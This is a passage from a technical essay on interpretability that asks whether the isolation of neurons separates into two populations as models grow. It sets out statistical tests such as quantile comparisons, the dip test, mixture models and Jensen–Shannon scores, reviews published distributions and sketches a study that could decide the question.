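A percentage of clean neurons or a group average can't show how isolation varies across a whole network. Dravid and colleagues found that the averages for matched and unmatched neurons diverge as models grow, and they describe this as two populations separating. But a single population in which every neuron changes by the same amount could produce the same averages. To tell these apart, researchers need the full distribution of isolation across neurons at several model sizes.

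### Four patterns

In a bimodal split, the distribution has one peak for mixed neurons and another for clean ones, with few neurons in between. The peaks move further apart as models grow. In a uniform shift, the whole distribution moves sideways and keeps its shape.

Two other patterns are easy to mistake for a split. In the first, the distribution keeps a single peak while its upper tail lengthens. The cleanest neurons become much cleaner and typical neurons hardly change, but neurons remain at every level in between. In the second, there are two groups that stay as clean as before while their proportions change. Something like this happened in the toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues, where the share of clean neurons fell once there were more neurons than features.

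The table shows how each pattern would change the distribution between a small and a large network. The numbers are invented, and the unit is the standard deviation of ordinary neurons. In the two rows with separate groups, the clean group makes up 2.5% of neurons in the small network, where it is centred 4 units above the rest, and 0.5% in the large one.

| Pattern | Change in median | Change in 90th percentile | Change in 99.9th percentile | Peaks in the large network |
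|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform shift (every neuron gains 0.5) | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | as before |
| Widening split (clean group gains 3, the rest lose 0.2) | −0.2 | −0.3 | +2.1 | two, further apart |
| Lengthening upper tail (neurons above the median end up 1.5 times as far from it) | 0 | +0.6 | +1.5 | one |
| Changed proportions only | 0 | −0.1 | −0.9 | two, in the same places |

The choice of percentile matters when the clean group is small. In the widening split, the 99th percentile would drop by 1.9 even though every clean neuron became cleaner. That percentile falls inside the clean group when the group makes up 2.5% of neurons, but outside it when the group makes up 0.5%.

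Comparing neurons by rank has the opposite problem. Suppose the small network has 40,000 neurons, the large one has 2 million, and only the proportion of neurons in each group changes. The score of the 500th cleanest neuron rises from 4.0 to 5.6 because the clean group has grown from 1,000 neurons to 10,000, so the top 500 are now its top 5% rather than its top half. The same change therefore looks like a decline by percentile and an improvement by rank, although neither group has become more or less clean. A histogram with a logarithmic count axis would show the change in proportions, because it keeps small groups visible.

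### Why two averages don't settle it

Matching selects a smaller share of neurons in larger models, so the matched mean could rise even if the neurons didn't change. The smaller share can't be the whole explanation, because it would also raise the unmatched mean, and Dravid and colleagues found that that mean fell.

But selection and a uniform shift together could explain the direction of both trends. Suppose isolation follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the matched neurons are those with the highest isolation, the top 10% in a small network and the top 5% in a large one.

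The table shows the two means if no neuron changes, and if every neuron also becomes 0.15 standard deviations less clean:

| | Matched mean | Unmatched mean |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, 10% matched | 1.76 | −0.20 |
| Large network, 5% matched, no neuron changes | 2.06 | −0.11 |
| Large network, 5% matched, every neuron loses 0.15 | 1.91 | −0.26 |

In the second row, both means rise because the neurons that moved from the matched group to the unmatched one average about 1.45, which is low for the first group and high for the second. In the last row, the matched mean rises and the unmatched mean falls, even though every neuron got worse by the same amount and there is only one bell curve. Any uniform decline between about 0.09 and 0.31 would move the means in the same directions. If the matched share instead fell from 2.5% to 0.5%, that range would be about 0.05 to 0.55.

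Real matching doesn't select neurons this precisely. If isolation correlated at only 0.5 with whatever determines a match, the selection effect would be half as large, and a uniform decline would have to be between about 0.04 and 0.15 in the example with 10% and 5%. I don't think a uniform decline is the most likely explanation of the findings, since it would have to be about the right size in both language and vision models, but the published averages can't rule it out.

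Comparing the same share of neurons at every model size would reduce the problem. Researchers could rank neurons by their highest correlation with any neuron in the partner model, then compare the mean isolation of the top 0.5% with that of the rest. If isolation shifted uniformly and its relationship to correlation stayed the same, both means would move by the same amount. If the top group's mean rose while the other fell, a uniform shift alone couldn't explain it, but the rise could still come from a longer upper tail rather than a second peak.

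The vision results are also limited because GPT-5.4 gave only a yes-or-no verdict on each neuron. If neurons pass whenever their isolation exceeds some fixed level, a uniform shift can change the pass rates of two groups by very different amounts. For example, if isolation follows a bell curve, an improvement of 0.3 standard deviations raises a pass rate of 50% to 62%, but a pass rate of 95% to only 97%. A uniform shift shouldn't move the two pass rates in opposite directions, though, unless membership of the groups also changes.

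### The distribution that the allocation model implies

The allocation model behind the polarization prediction doesn't by itself imply a second peak among the positive isolation scores. In its published solution, the feature of rank $r$ has a score of $s(r) = (r_0/r)^\beta - 1$ up to the cutoff rank $r_0$, and zero beyond it. Dravid and colleagues don't report the calculation below, which is based on that equation.

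A feature scores above some value $x$ if its rank is below $r_0(1+x)^{-1/\beta}$. For a large network, the share of positive scores above $x$ is therefore close to $(1+x)^{-1/\beta}$, and their density is

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}(1+x)^{-1/\beta - 1}$$

This density only falls as $x$ increases. The full distribution consists of a very large number of features at zero and a smooth tail of positive scores.

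The table uses the same settings as the earlier example ($\beta = 2$, $\kappa = 1$ and a detection threshold of $\tau = 3$) and assumes four features per neuron:

| | 10,000 neurons | 1,000,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Features with a score of zero | 99.75% | 99.975% |
| Median positive score | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 90th percentile of positive scores | 83 | 97 |
| Highest score | 10,200 | 1,002,000 |
| Mean score of detectable features | 197 | 1,997 |
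| Median score of detectable features | 14.4 | 14.9 |
| Share of detectable features' total score that comes from the top tenth | 85% | 98% |

The mean for detectable features rises tenfold while their median stays near 15, so of the four patterns, this is closest to a lengthening upper tail. Most of the distribution of positive scores has barely changed, though the rise in the mean could easily make it look as if the whole group had moved away from the rest.

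This also gives a way to test the allocation model without knowing the true isolation scores. If an indirect measure of selectivity rises and falls with the isolation score, its median among matched neurons should stay nearly constant as networks grow, even if its mean rises steeply. A nearly constant median would be stronger evidence for a split than the rise in the mean. A large rise in the median would suggest that typical matched neurons are improving more than the allocation model allows.

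The calculation describes features and doesn't determine the distribution over neurons. At 10,000 neurons, about 50 detectable features each dominate a neuron, and the model doesn't specify the mixtures in the remaining 9,950 or so. Each of those neurons might respond weakly to hundreds of features, or many might get 40% of their variance from a single feature, and the two cases would produce very different histograms. Taken literally, a score of zero means that a feature contributes nothing to any neuron, so we have to read zero as "very small" for the remaining neurons to contain a mixture.

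### The number of peaks depends on the scale

Researchers often use a logarithmic scale to plot quantities that range from near zero to a million. Rescaling changes how much of the axis each range of scores occupies, so it can create or remove peaks. In the distribution above, the density of positive scores falls steadily on an ordinary scale, but on a logarithmic scale it rises to a peak at $s = \beta$ and then falls. The zeros have no logarithm, so a researcher might add a small constant, such as 0.01, to every score before plotting. The zeros then form a tall peak at the far left and the positive scores form a separate hump, giving two peaks where the ordinary scale shows one.

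Another natural scale, from 0 to 1, is $q = s/(1+s)$, the share of variance that a feature supplies in its best neuron. With $\beta = 2$, about 5% of the positive scores have $q$ below 0.1, and 32% have $q$ above 0.9. The density of positive scores increases with $q$ throughout the range, and the zero scores are all at $q = 0$. On this scale, the allocation model does predict two peaks.

Whether a change counts as a uniform shift also depends on the scale. If every neuron's score doubles, all the scores move by the same distance on a logarithmic scale. On a linear scale, a score of 10 rises by 10 and a score of 0.1 rises by 0.1, so the upper tail appears to lengthen.

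Rescaling the scores doesn't change the order of the neurons, so the same neuron remains the median. It also can't fill a gap. If no neuron scores between 1 and 5, the corresponding range will be empty on any scale. A nearly empty gap is therefore much better evidence for two kinds of neurons than a shallow dip between two humps. When the evidence is less clear than a nearly empty gap, researchers should choose the scale before they see the results and release the individual scores so that others can try other scales.

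### Tests for two groups

The simplest test for a uniform shift is to compare quantiles across model sizes. If the 10th, 50th, 90th and 99.9th percentiles all move by the same amount, within sampling error, the shape of the distribution hasn't changed. If they don't, a uniform shift alone can't explain the change, but the quantiles won't show whether there are two peaks.

Hartigan's dip test checks whether a distribution has more than one peak. It compares the cumulative distribution (the share of neurons below each value) with that of the closest single-peaked distribution, and the dip is the largest vertical gap between the two. To find out whether chance could explain the dip, researchers compare it with the dips in random samples of the same size from a flat distribution.

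The dip test can miss small groups of neurons. A group that makes up a share $p$ of neurons can add a dip of at most $p/2$ to an otherwise single-peaked distribution, however far away it is. With $n$ neurons, chance alone produces dips of up to roughly $0.5/\sqrt{n}$ in 95% of samples. A group of clean neurons that makes up 0.5% of the total can produce a dip of at most 0.0025, so detecting it takes about 40,000 neurons. Wang and colleagues sampled 1,000 neurons per model, which would include about five from such a group, far too few for the test to detect.

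With millions of neurons, the dip test will detect tiny irregularities that don't matter, so the size of the dip is more informative than its statistical significance. Combining layers can also produce two peaks if neurons in early and late layers differ, even if each layer has only one peak. Researchers should therefore run the test within each layer as well as on the whole network.

A mixture model estimates the centre and width of each group and the proportion of neurons in it, and can find groups that overlap too much to form separate peaks. Two equally common groups with bell curves of the same width produce two peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. The usual mistake is to compare the fit of two bell curves with the fit of one. Two bell curves will nearly always fit a skewed distribution better than one symmetrical curve, whether or not there are two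 groups. For example, the positive scores in the allocation model are skewed even on a logarithmic scale, so this comparison would favour two groups even though a single smooth formula generates all the scores.

A fairer test compares a mixture of two bell curves with a single skewed curve by how well each predicts neurons left out of the fit. If the mixture predicts better, its two groups should also follow a consistent pattern across model sizes. If the split is widening, their centres should move steadily apart as models grow. If only the share of neurons in each group changes, a mixture with the same two centres at every size should fit about as well as one whose centres can move.

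### The Jensen–Shannon separability score

All of these tests require a score for each neuron. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, propose one that uses the full range of a neuron's activations rather than only the strongest. They start with texts that have one of $k$ labels, such as the topics world, sports, business and science, and estimate the distribution $f_i$ of a neuron's activation for each label. The score is

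$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

where $M$ is the average of the $k$ distributions and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The score is 0 if the neuron's activations are distributed in the same way for every label, and 1 if the distributions don't overlap at all.

In Gemma-2-2B, the average score for the four news topics was 0.37 for ordinary neurons (coordinates of the vector $h$, not MLP neurons), compared with 0.65 for an SAE with about 16,000 features and 0.71 for one with about 65,000. Fereidouni and colleagues plotted the activations of a few individual neurons, but their main results are layer averages, and they didn't compare the same kind of model at different sizes.

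Separability differs slightly from isolation. A neuron that always has one activation level on sports and another on the other three topics scores 0.64, while a neuron with a different level for each of the four topics scores 1, although it responds to all of them. Fereidouni and colleagues partly correct for this by assigning a score of 1 to neurons that are active for only one label and completely inactive otherwise. In many language models, however, neurons almost always have a small nonzero activation, so the rule would rarely apply. The score also depends on the list of labels, as the probing measures do.

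Researchers can also use the same formula to compare populations of neurons. They could take the distributions of isolation in a small and a large model, line up their medians, and calculate the Jensen–Shannon distance between the distributions. After a uniform shift, the distance would be close to zero. A large distance would mean that the shape had changed, but researchers would still need a histogram to see how.

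Two peaks in a single neuron's activations are easy to confuse with a bimodal split across neurons. A neuron can have two peaks if, for example, it is either strongly active or nearly silent. That could make it a very clean detector, but it doesn't show whether the network's neurons form two groups.

### Published distributions

No published study appears to report the full distribution of isolation over neurons at several sizes of one model family. The closest work, *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024), scored more than 70 million units in 835 vision models. It replaced the people in the earlier task, who chose between two new images, with a model of image similarity. A unit's score is the average probability of choosing correctly over 20 such tasks, where guessing gives 0.5.

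The automated scores correlated at 0.80 with people's scores for individual units, close to the estimated maximum of 0.82 given the noise in people's answers. The researchers also used the method to pick the 42 easiest and 42 hardest new units in each of two networks. When they tested these on 236 people, the results matched the predictions well.

They published histograms for 15 models, chosen for their especially high, average or low variation between units. The models with low or average variation had a single peak, with a longer tail towards low scores. The five with the highest variation had two peaks, one of them only slightly above 0.5. So some vision models do seem to have two groups of units, with most units in the interpretable group and the rest close to unreadable. Dravid and colleagues describe the reverse, a small clean group and a large mixed one.

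The contradiction may not be real, because the task is easy for most units. The 95th percentile was around 0.95 in all the models, which leaves almost no room for exceptionally clean units to stand out. As in the test with people, a high score also doesn't show that a unit has only one meaning. Unreadable units are easier to find in the histograms than a small group of very pure ones.

They also can't show the effect of size, because the researchers ordered the 835 models by average score, and the models differ in architecture and training. The researchers also found that models that classify images more accurately tended to have lower average scores (a correlation of −0.54), but units in the relatively wide layers of a network tended to have higher scores. Width may not be the cause of those higher scores, since wide layers tend to be in particular parts of a network.

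*Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes the scores of 50 sparse autoencoder features as bimodal, with one cluster between 0.08 and 0.11 and another between 0.16 and 0.19. With so few features, a histogram can have two humps by chance. If we expect eight features in a bar, the actual number will typically be off by two or three. The clusters might be real, but finding out would take a formal test or a larger sample.

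In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), average scores stayed similar as the autoencoder got wider, while the best scores kept rising and more features exceeded any given threshold. Both increases could come from a longer upper tail, but they could also come from having more features, even if the distribution of scores stayed the same. For example, the highest of 10,000 random draws from a bell curve is typically about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of a million is about 4.9. Comparing the 99.9th percentile at each width would avoid both problems.

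### A study that could decide

The models should come from one family and train on the same data. Pythia meets both conditions, but its models vary in depth as well as width, so a new family with a fixed number of layers would make the results easier to interpret. It should include at least five or six sizes, and more than one learning rate at some of them, since the learning rate alone changed the number of clean neurons in toy networks. Training length also matters, because a large model that had trained for relatively less time might look cleaner for that reason alone. When Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel followed one vision network through training, the average score rose to about 0.93 after the first pass through the data and then declined.

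The researchers should score every neuron if the measure makes that practical, or otherwise draw a large random sample from each layer. They would need to sample about 20,000 neurons to get 100 from a group that makes up 0.5% of the network. Zimmermann and colleagues chose a layer first and then a unit within it. This keeps the largest layers from dominating the sample, but researchers must weight the results by layer size to describe the whole network.

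Researchers should use the same measure at every model size and know how noisy it is, because noise can hide a split. Suppose two equally common groups each have a standard deviation of 1 and their centres are 3 apart, which gives two clear peaks. If the measurement adds noise with a standard deviation of 1.2, each group's standard deviation grows to about 1.56. The centres are then less than two standard deviations apart, so the peaks merge. If the noise differs between model sizes, the shape of the distribution will seem to change even when it hasn't. Scoring each neuron twice, on separate sets of text, would show how much of the spread is noise.

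The researchers should match neurons and score their isolation separately, ideally on different datasets that each cover a broad range of inputs. Otherwise, a gap in a single dataset could both make a neuron look mixed and prevent it from matching. They should also publish each neuron's highest correlation with the partner model, not just whether it has a match. Others could then compare equal shares of neurons, or check whether isolation rises gradually with correlation or jumps at some point.

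The researchers should publish the score, layer and correlation of every neuron they test. A widening split would appear as two peaks in most layers, with a gap between them that persists after accounting for noise and deepens as networks grow. If all the quantiles moved together, that would support a uniform shift, and the divergence in the group averages would be largely an effect of selection.

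Part of this work requires no new training. The weights of all the Pythia models are public, and vocabulary kurtosis depends only on weights, so anyone could calculate it without sampling noise for every neuron at every size and plot the distributions. Matching takes more computation, but Dravid and colleagues have already done it. This analysis would show whether the rise they report comes from most matched neurons or from a few extreme ones. It wouldn't settle what happens to isolation in general, because kurtosis misses many kinds of clean neurons.
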